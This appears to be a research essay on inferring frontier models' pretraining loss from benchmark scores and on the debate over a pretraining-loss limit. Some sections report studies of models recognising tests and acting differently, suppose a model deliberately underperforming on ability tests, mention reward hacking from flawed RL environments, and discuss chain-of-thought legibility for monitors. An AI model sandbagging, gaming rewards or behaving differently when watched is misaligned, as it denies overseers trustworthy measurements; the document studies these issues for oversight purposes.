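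Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on strings of random signs, each +1 or −1. The network has to output the product of a few of the signs without being told which ones matter. If three of 50 signs matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess based on only two of the right signs is no better than chance, because the third flips the answer half the time. For most of the networks they tried, loss and accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved abruptly.

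In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed almost immediately, as some should if such a network searched at random until it found the solution. They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew throughout the plateau, and that it behaved differently when they trained the network on noise. Unlike Nanda's measures, this quantity doesn't require knowing the solution in advance, but it does require access to the weights. How long a run took depended heavily on its random starting weights, which an outsider can't see either.

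In both experiments, the loss on unseen examples, the kind of quantity Pachocki wants to limit, did not change while the mechanism was forming. Pretraining loss on a large body of text falls steadily, but it averages over many skills. If one skill affects one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2, the average drops by 0.0002, a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 in OpenAI's series.

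### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Large language models also seemed to gain abilities suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. They claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), while continuous ones change smoothly.

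Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model has probability p of getting each token right. An exact-match rule gives credit only if the whole answer is correct, so the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Its loss per token on these answers is −ln p.

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Exact match | Chance of no correct answer in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% | 91% |
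| 60% | 0.511 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.223 | 10.7% | about 0% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 34.9% | about 0% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90.4% | about 0% |

Per-token accuracy rises evenly for most of the table, but exact match gains less than 3 points as per-token accuracy goes from 50% to 70%, and nearly 80 points as it goes from 80% to 99%. A tester with 100 questions would most likely report that the model with 60% per-token accuracy could not do the task at all.

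This breaks the assumption that b is constant in the equation Y = a + bV. Here the score is e^(−10L), where L is the loss on the answers. Reducing L by 0.01 adds about 0.01 points to the score of the model at 50% and about 3.7 points to that of the model at 90%. From a test of 1,000 questions, an observer could infer L to within about 0.004 for the model at 90%, but only to within about 0.1 for the model at 50%. If the API reveals the probabilities of individual tokens, the observer can avoid this problem by using those instead.

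Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that modular arithmetic and several other tasks still show discontinuities under the metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues prefer. It also questions their criterion for a jump, which compares the full range of scores with the typical step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the emergence score would be only 8.5 (a range of 85 points divided by a typical step of 10), which is below the threshold for a jump.

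*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares small models trained on addition with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Each model was scored on a continuous measure, its loss on the token it predicted worst, yet the models still fell into two groups instead of spreading out evenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same moment in training, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

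An observer who sees a benchmark score jump should rescore the same answers with a continuous measure before concluding anything about the training run. If the jump disappears, the scoring rule produced it. If it remains, something in the model probably changed quickly, though the average pretraining loss may not have.

### Abilities that appeared at the same loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. The researchers, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks. The last column gives the rank correlation between score and loss, which would be −1 if the score rose every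 time the loss fell.

| What the benchmarks test | Benchmarks (English, Chinese) | Scores start to rise | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | from the start | −0.996, −0.984 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag, ClozeT | from the start | −0.996, −0.986 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, C3 | from the start | −0.977, −0.988 |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | from the start | −0.978, −0.947 |
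| School, university and professional exams | MMLU, C-Eval | at a loss of about 2.2 | −0.804, −0.831 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese | at a loss of about 2.2 | −0.975, −0.948 |

Checkpoints with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever the model's size. On the exams and word problems, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, varying the size and the amount of text. Their scores followed the same curves, and none got clearly above chance on the four harder benchmarks.

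Du and colleagues also tested whether Schaeffer's explanation could account for the threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave the correct option, and the threshold was still there. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. This score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that gives each option 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting more questions right.

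Outsiders could use a threshold like this to test whether a model's loss has crossed a given level, without knowing a or b. If models exceed chance on MMLU only when their loss is below 2.2, a score clearly above chance shows that the loss is below 2.2. Pachocki's pairing of abilities with loss levels would allow the same inference if it were reliable.

The loss threshold of 2.2 in Du's models held for a fixed body of training text, tokenizer and architecture. The researchers warn that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable, so the figure can't be applied to OpenAI's losses. They add that instruction tuning, which trains a base model on examples of instructions and good responses, can improve MMLU scores. A tester who has only the finished product could therefore see the ability in a model whose base loss never crossed the threshold.

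### Equal loss with unequal performance

Later work supports Du's result when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that models trained on the same data to a similar loss perform almost equally well on other tests, even if their training setups differ. Of the choices it examines, the pretraining data has the largest effect on the relationship between loss and performance on other tests.

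Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give examples of how large that effect can be. They reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on two collections of web-derived text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, models from both collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the curves separated, and the C4 models did much better on HellaSwag even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better than C4 when they measured loss on C4, but measuring loss on code reversed the ranking.

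OpenAI measures its models' loss on code too. Two companies' models could have equal loss on that code but differ considerably in other areas if one was trained on more code. Comparing successive models from one company avoids some of this problem, but only if the company kept its data mixture roughly constant, which outsiders generally can't check.

Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of the 46 tasks in Gadre's data, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. These results are much less favourable than those from Du's 12 tasks, partly because Gadre's models used several training collections. The range of losses may also explain part of the difference. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group of models because their losses were too close together,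 but it did show one over Gadre's wider range. Gadre and colleagues found a regular relationship when they averaged errors over many tasks, so an average is probably a better proxy for loss than any single benchmark.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports the same problem in models trained on a chemical corpus rather than ordinary text. Their pretraining loss fell consistently as the researchers increased the model size and the data, up to 42.4 billion tokens. For some tasks, though, the loss alone did not predict how well the models did, and the researchers had to look for other predictors. Models with different architectures can also reach the same pretraining loss but perform differently after further training on a specific task, as Tay and colleagues found in earlier work cited by Du and colleagues.

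### When training changes the response to a test

Models can also learn to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness (a model recognising or suspecting that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of test cases when it is unaware of the test and in 10% when it is aware. If it is aware in 2% of cases, the measured misbehaviour rate is 29.6%, and if it is aware in 20.6%, the rate is 25.9%. The model appears almost 4 percentage points safer, although its behaviour in each condition has not changed. If an aware model instead gave deliberately weak answers on an ability test, its score would fall, and anyone inferring its loss from that score would overestimate the loss. The same score would then correspond to different losses at two checkpoints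 of a single run, which is a failure of measurement invariance like the one between two laboratories.

To correct for this, the tester would need to measure the awareness rate. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) show in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that this is hard to do. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. At every stage, the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each, and another language model rated how clearly each answer expressed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3.

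In the version with 32 billion parameters, 0.9% of the base model's answers scored above zero for awareness. That share rose to 3.4% after training on example responses, 3.8% after training on human-style preferences between answers, and 6.1% after training to reason at length. Over the same stages, the 7-billion version went from 0.5% to 3.7%, then 2.5% and 3.2%, so its whole increase came from the training on example responses. These shares are much lower than OpenAI and Apollo's 20.6%, although the models, prompts and judges were different.

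The choice of scale made an even bigger difference. When Heidari and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, 9% and 15% of the scores for the two base models were above zero, compared with 57% to 67% at every later stage. The two scales agreed on 86% to 91% of the base models' answers but only 37% to 47% of the later ones. The awareness measure thus had the same defect as the benchmarks it was supposed to correct.

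Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness inside the models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and found the average difference in the network's internal activity. This difference helped separate benchmark questions from ordinary conversations in all six models they tested, and in Olmo 3 it was already present before any later training. But it barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19, roughly what a random direction in the network gave. Discarding the answers that mention being tested therefore doesn't solve the problem, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. However, the internal difference may mostly reflect the format of benchmark questions.

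Researchers still disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. According to Heidari and colleagues' review of recent work, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness had little causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stated awareness increased how often one model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests on a safety benchmark. OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour less frequent, so awareness may account for some of the improvement from their safety training. Li and colleagues (2026) found models more sensitive to safety tests than to ability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for observers who infer loss from ability scores.

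Loss itself should be less vulnerable to this problem, because the base model only predicts existing text and produces no answer that it could adjust for an evaluator.

### From small models to frontier models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a network that performs one task with one circuit. They point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their measures apply only to their own small networks. Nobody has shown that a frontier model has a comparable internal signal thousands of training steps before it gains a dangerous ability.

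Du's largest model is closer to a commercial one but still small by current standards. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, estimated at the usual six per parameter per token. That is around a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions for recent Claude models. Du and colleagues say that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales. Their experiments also stop before the long RL that companies now use, so we can't tell from them how much ability a given base loss leads to in a finished product.

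Small runs take little enough compute that Barak and colleagues could run a million trials to learn how much depends on chance. A company may train its largest model only once. If abilities do fall into two groups across random seeds, an outsider who sees a single model can't tell whether its result is typical for its loss.

These researchers also had nothing to gain from a particular result. They chose their validation text and benchmarks to understand the models, and they published findings that complicated their conclusions. A company close to a limit has a stake in the result, and Lourie's reversals show that the choice of validation text can change which of two models seems better.

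For frontier models, the counterexamples are more useful than the regularities. One pair of models of any size with equal loss but unequal performance disproves the claim that loss alone determines ability. But to estimate how large the discrepancy would be for GPT-5.6 Sol or a new Claude model, an observer needs losses and scores for several frontier models from the same developer.

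## Developers' published loss curves set against benchmark scores

Anthropic published losses and scores for its frontier models on 4 December 2026, in the reply to OpenAI by Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. The reply also compares OpenAI's losses with scores that Anthropic calculated for OpenAI's models. These records are weaker evidence than an experiment, because each model differs from its predecessor in its pretraining, its RL and much else, and because the companies chose what to publish. But they include several models with almost the same loss, so they give some idea of how much scores can differ at a similar loss.

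### Anthropic's losses

The fullest press account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values below. Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos are lines of Claude models. The AECI is Anthropic's score for a model's overall ability, and higher is better.

| Model | Month | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
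| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9, 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September or November 2026 (see below) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| First internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Second internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
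| Third internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic had not released any of the three internal models when Kaplan published the chart. In the caption, he identifies the one with the lowest loss as the most capable model Anthropic uses internally. Its AECI is 6.9 points higher than that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model then available to customers.

If the chart is accurate, an Anthropic base model had a loss below 0.23 by the end of November 2026. Nobody could have established this by testing Fable 5.2, because its loss had not fallen below 0.23.

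### Why the two companies' losses differ in height

Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of the 0.761 that OpenAI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't mean Fable 5.2 predicts text better.

The tokenizer alone can produce a misleading difference. Suppose company A reports 0.80 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) and its tokens average 4 bytes of text. Company B reports 0.72 nats per token, with tokens that average 3.6 bytes. The conversion is

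bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Dividing a model's loss in nats per token by the average number of bytes per token, and then by 0.693 (ln 2), gives its loss in bits per byte. For model A this is 0.80 / (4 × 0.693), and for model B it is 0.72 / (3.6 × 0.693). Both come to about 0.29 bits per byte, so the two models compress the text equally well. Yet only B would breach a limit that prohibits losses below 0.75 nats per token.

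Converting to bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer, but a shared measure would also have to fix several other choices, including the test text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticise the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single undivided body of held-out text, since any such text mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 separate domains. On a test that is half code and half prose, a model with losses of 0.6 on code and 1.4 on prose has the same average as one with losses of 0.8 and 1.2. A limit on the average would treat the two models alike, though the first is much better at code.

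Measured loss also depends on context length, because a model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. Suppose a model's loss is 1.1 on the first 1,000 tokens of a file and 0.7 on the rest. An evaluator who feeds it an 8,000-token file in one piece gets an average of 0.75, while one who cuts the file into eight 1,000-token pieces and tests each separately gets about 1.1.

The companies would also need to check for contamination, which is test text that has leaked into the training data. Memorising 5% of the test tokens would lower a model's measured loss from 0.80 to 0.76. That drop equals about three months of progress at the recent rate Cotra and Denain estimated for OpenAI.

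### Whether the bend in OpenAI's curve is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this in thezvi, doubts it but thinks it is possible because OpenAI has so little held-out data.

A small test set is more likely to distort the height of the loss curve than its shape. OpenAI tested all its models on the same text, so a sample with unusually easy files would lower every model's loss. The sample would distort the shape only if particular generations of models did unusually well or badly on the sampled files.

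An uncorrected change of tokenizer could have hidden some early progress. If GPT-4o's new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, its loss of 0.904 would be 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. The fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then be 0.033 instead of 0.006. But this would affect only that one step in 2024 and could not explain the steep fall in 2026.

Contamination could affect the later models, but it would have to be extensive. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, and a model starting at 0.80 would have to memorise about 15% of the test to show that fall without any real improvement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code. This keeps the difficulty constant, but the longer a company uses the same text, the more likely it is to leak into training data.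 Microsoft's result of 0.819 on the same set is mildly reassuring, since a leak confined to OpenAI's training data would not have helped Microsoft's model.

Anthropic's curve is a partial check, because it comes from different models and text. Percentage falls are easier to compare than the losses themselves, because a change of units multiplies every loss by the same number and leaves the percentages unchanged. OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, which is about 20% a year for a model at 0.80, up from about 2%. Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It has since fallen by about 13% a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and by about 22% a year across the three internal models.

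Anthropic also seems to have sped up in 2026, though by a factor of two to four instead of seven or more. The higher figure is based on three models over three months. The two texts probably also have different loss floors, and the same improvement lowers the loss by a smaller percentage on a text with more unpredictable content. These results make it unlikely that the bend in OpenAI's curve is entirely an artefact, but its size is still uncertain.

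### Equal losses with unequal scores

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both combine results on many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that this places models and benchmarks on one scale, and that it can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. In its usual form, the method assumes that

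expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

This form shows why single benchmarks stop being useful. With k = 1, a model whose capability rises from 4 to 5 gains only about one percentage point on a benchmark of difficulty 0, from 98.2% to 99.3%, but goes from 27% to 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 5. An index can therefore track progress for much longer than any one test, provided researchers keep adding harder benchmarks.

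In Anthropic's 2026 figures, the AECI is a good proxy for loss. Seven models in the table have both numbers for that year, and in 20 of the 21 pairs the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, the first internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. A straight line fitted to the seven models rises by about 5.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. The models lie about 2 points from the line on average, so someone who knew the line could usually have inferred a model's loss from its score to within about 0.003.

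The same line would be badly wrong for the older Sonnet models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the line would predict a loss 0.019 lower, but their losses were equal to three decimal places. The relationship between loss and score probably looks so close in 2026 because Anthropic was improving its pretraining and its RL at the same time.

OpenAI's models provide more comparisons of this kind. IT之家 gives the AECI scores that Kaplan matched with OpenAI's losses.

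| Comparison | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 0.904, 0.904 | 127, 142.5 |
| o1, then o3 | 0.904, 0.902 | 142.5, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | 0.876, 0.902 | 137, 149 |
| Claude 3.5, then 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279, 0.279 | 130, 132.9 |
| Claude 3.6, then 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279, 0.279 | 132.9, 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The industry's reaction at the time fits this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 is 4 points ahead of Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the AECI, so the index can also hide a weakness that matters a great deal to customers.

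GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come closest in the table to a comparison of pretraining alone, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. An observer who calibrated on those two models would infer from o3's score of 149 that its loss was about 0.84. Its true loss was 0.902, and the error of 0.06 is equivalent to more than four months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

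Kaplan concludes, in a sentence Faisal quotes, that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Among Du's small models, an outsider could infer from an exam score above chance that the loss had fallen below 2.2. After heavy RL, a high score no longer shows that the loss is low. A low score can still be evidence that the loss is high, if every base model below a given loss reliably becomes a product with at least a certain score. But a developer under a limit has a reason to keep its scores low.

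### What happens between the two measurements

RL takes place after the loss is measured and before the benchmarks are run, and on the benchmarks the model often writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges, in the caveats that Mint lists, that such reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, which gives it an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. RL that teaches it to prefer the successful approach, or to check its work and start again, could raise its score from 10% towards 88%. Its loss on a sample of company code need not change, since OpenAI and Anthropic measure that loss before RL begins. This fits Pachocki's view that RL draws out abilities the base model already has.

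The models in the table may be such cases. We would expect identical losses if GPT-4o and o1 share a base model, and if the three Sonnets share one too. If so, they show how much RL can add to one base model, but they are not evidence that two *different* base models with equal loss can have unequal abilities. Lourie's comparison of models trained on different data is still better evidence for that.

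The loss depends on when the developer measures it. During pretraining, the learning rate sets how much the network's weights change at each step. Developers usually reduce it near the end, and the loss then falls faster for a while. A reading from before this stage may be well above the final loss, even though most of the training is over. Testing the released model wouldn't recover the base model's loss, because RL changes the probabilities the model assigns to text.

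Improvements in loss and in benchmark scores have even sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to RL. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for most of the following period. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, as 机器之心 reports. Someone using the ECI to date changes in OpenAI's pretraining would have wrongly inferred one in 2024 and probably underestimated the one in 2026.

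### How far public models trail internal ones

Both curves include models that the public can't use, so readers can estimate the lag between a hidden crossing and the release of a model that has crossed the same level. If the dates on the chart mark the end of pretraining, the lag is the difference between two dates, but if they mark release, the crossing happened earlier than the chart suggests.

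The chart's dates for Anthropic's released models seem mostly to be release dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives 22 September as the release date of Opus 5.5, which matches its place on the chart. It also cites a post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June. The chart places Mythos Preview in April, so that date cannot be when its training ended.

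机器之心 says that Fable 5.2 came out in September, whereas Tech Trenches gives 9 November. Either the news report is mistaken or the chart uses an earlier date for the model, such as when Anthropic tested it. The estimates below use 9 November. The dates of the internal models cannot be release dates, so each is best read as a month by which the model existed.

| Evidence | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
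| Anthropic had Mythos in February and held it back until June | about 4 months |
| An internal Claude model had a loss of 0.238 in August, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with 0.237 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| An internal Claude model had an AECI of 181.8 in September, and no released Claude model had matched it by 4 December | more than 9 weeks |
| Anthropic's best internal model was 0.012 below Fable 5.2 in November | 12 weeks at the internal models' rate of progress, 20 at the released models' rate |
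| OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra | about 10 weeks at OpenAI's recent rate |

These estimates agree fairly well on a lag of about two to five months. But they cover only the part of the lag before release, and some assume steady progress. Anthropic has since postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January.

Outsiders did not learn a model's loss when it was released, either. Those relying on the developer's own figures had to wait until December 2026 for the losses of all the Claude models. That was less than a month after the release of Fable 5.2 but more than three and a half years after the release of Claude 1.

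### The dispute over a limit on loss

Pachocki acknowledged four problems with using loss as a shared metric. Laboratories use different test sets and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers the first of these fairly easy to solve, because a reasonable third party could make a dataset for evaluating all the frontier companies (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). It sees the second and fourth as problems of deciding when to apply a limit, and thinks the time to apply one has already come.

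Without knowing the floor, regulators still wouldn't know how to space a series of limits, because equal falls in loss wouldn't be equal improvements in prediction. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained.

Pachocki responds to the second problem by arguing that tasks go out of date. As OpenAI notes in its post, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's day by the time of GPT-4, and most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2. Loss on a fixed text can be measured for both models. The AECI also spans several generations, but it can include an ability only after somebody has built a test for it, whereas loss can fall before anyone has thought of a test for the abilities that come with it. Developers can also measure loss before they begin RL, when it is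 still possible to stop.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Other methods may forecast some benchmark scores just as well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict accuracy directly from the training budget. The logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, and they report that this direct approach extrapolated better. But it requires a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and an outsider can't see the budget any more easily than the loss.

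Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, which he considers easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues agree that it is, and give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test makes the loss infinite.

An auditor would notice that immediately, but a milder version could be more effective. If a model gives one token in 100 a probability a thousand times too low, its average loss rises by ln(1,000)/100, or about 0.07. This would raise a loss of 0.65 to 0.72, enough to comply with a minimum of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out anything the company has suppressed.

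Some choices are harder to classify as cheating. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate, add a second training objective, or adopt text diffusion, which generates text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time. 机器之心 lists all three among Kaplan's examples of changes that can make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL. He adds that this does the company almost no harm, because neither customers nor staff use the loss. To lower its ECI score, however, the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the result.

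The cost argument is persuasive for a product on sale but less so for an internal model, because a company could postpone part of the RL until after the test. So the choice between a loss limit and an ECI limit may matter less than whether an auditor sees the model the company actually uses.

Larsen and colleagues raise a further problem, which they call an overhang. Under a limit on loss, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in their largest runs. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could catch up very quickly. Others could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, but they still support the proposal because it would provide more time and almost every plan for slowing AI creates some overhang.

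The sharpest disagreement is about RL. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they consider a loss limit incomplete and think further limits could follow. Kaplan thinks a loss limit could be harmful because laboratories would turn to smaller base models with very intensive RL, and might move next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards), and he warns that a flaw in even one of them can teach a model to pursue the reward in unintended ways.

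Kaplan's numerical evidence comes from four models that went through later training together. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The base models get larger and stronger in that order. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score.

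This evidence doesn't establish his conclusion. The four models differ mainly in their base models, so the scores bear on whether stronger bases become better-behaved products. To support his argument, he would need to compare models with different amounts of RL, ideally a small base with a lot of RL and a large base with less. His evidence about RL is Anthropic's experience with faulty environments, which 机器之心 says contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

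OpenAI also has a safety argument for limiting pretraining. Kaplan accepts its finding that models with lower losses can do more without a written chain of thought, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan argues that better pretraining will also improve the models that monitor others. Pachocki doubts that monitoring will keep pace, and neither company has published a comparison of the two rates.

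### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index such as the ECI for models after RL, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measurements, covering the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators inside each company to check the figures, especially for unreleased models.

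A threshold on the ECI would also have problems. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model, so an index with that much uncertainty could not reliably show whether either model had crossed a limit set between them. Comparisons across companies are also uneven. Anthropic gave GPT-6.2 Astra an AECI of 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in their best internal ones.

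The last part of Kaplan's plan is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as capabilities work and which as exempt safety work. It similarly objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule for the postponed pretraining run or will see when it begins.

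Outsiders can calculate an ECI for released models without the developer's records, which is an advantage over loss. For internal models, they would depend on the company for the scores too. How much AI speeds up research is at least as hidden as the loss and harder to define.

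## Tests designed so that rival explanations predict different results

A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise because its developer improved the pretraining, added RL, or did both. To find out whether the pretraining loss fell, an outside observer needs a measurement for which these explanations predict different results. A differential signal is a pattern across two or more observables that we would expect if a claim is true but not under its main rivals. The most promising one for pretraining loss comes from comparing how well a model answers when it can and can't write out its reasoning.

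### What a result is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. An observer multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a result with a ratio of 4 should end at 4 to 1, or 80%.

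A company's unsupported claim is evidence only if the company would be less likely to make it if it were false. Outsiders can't check the dates of Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, but Tech Trenches still believes the company rescheduled something. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

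Suppose a company would report such a delay in its prospectus 90% of the time if the delay was real and 30% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the delay in the prospectus raises the probability that it is real from 50% to 75%. If the company would announce the delay in a blog post 90% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is about 1.1, and seeing the post raises the probability from 50% to only 53%.

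A rise in a single score can be measured precisely and still not help a tester choose between rival explanations. If better pretraining and more RL would each add 12 points to a benchmark, a 12-point gain has a likelihood ratio of 1.

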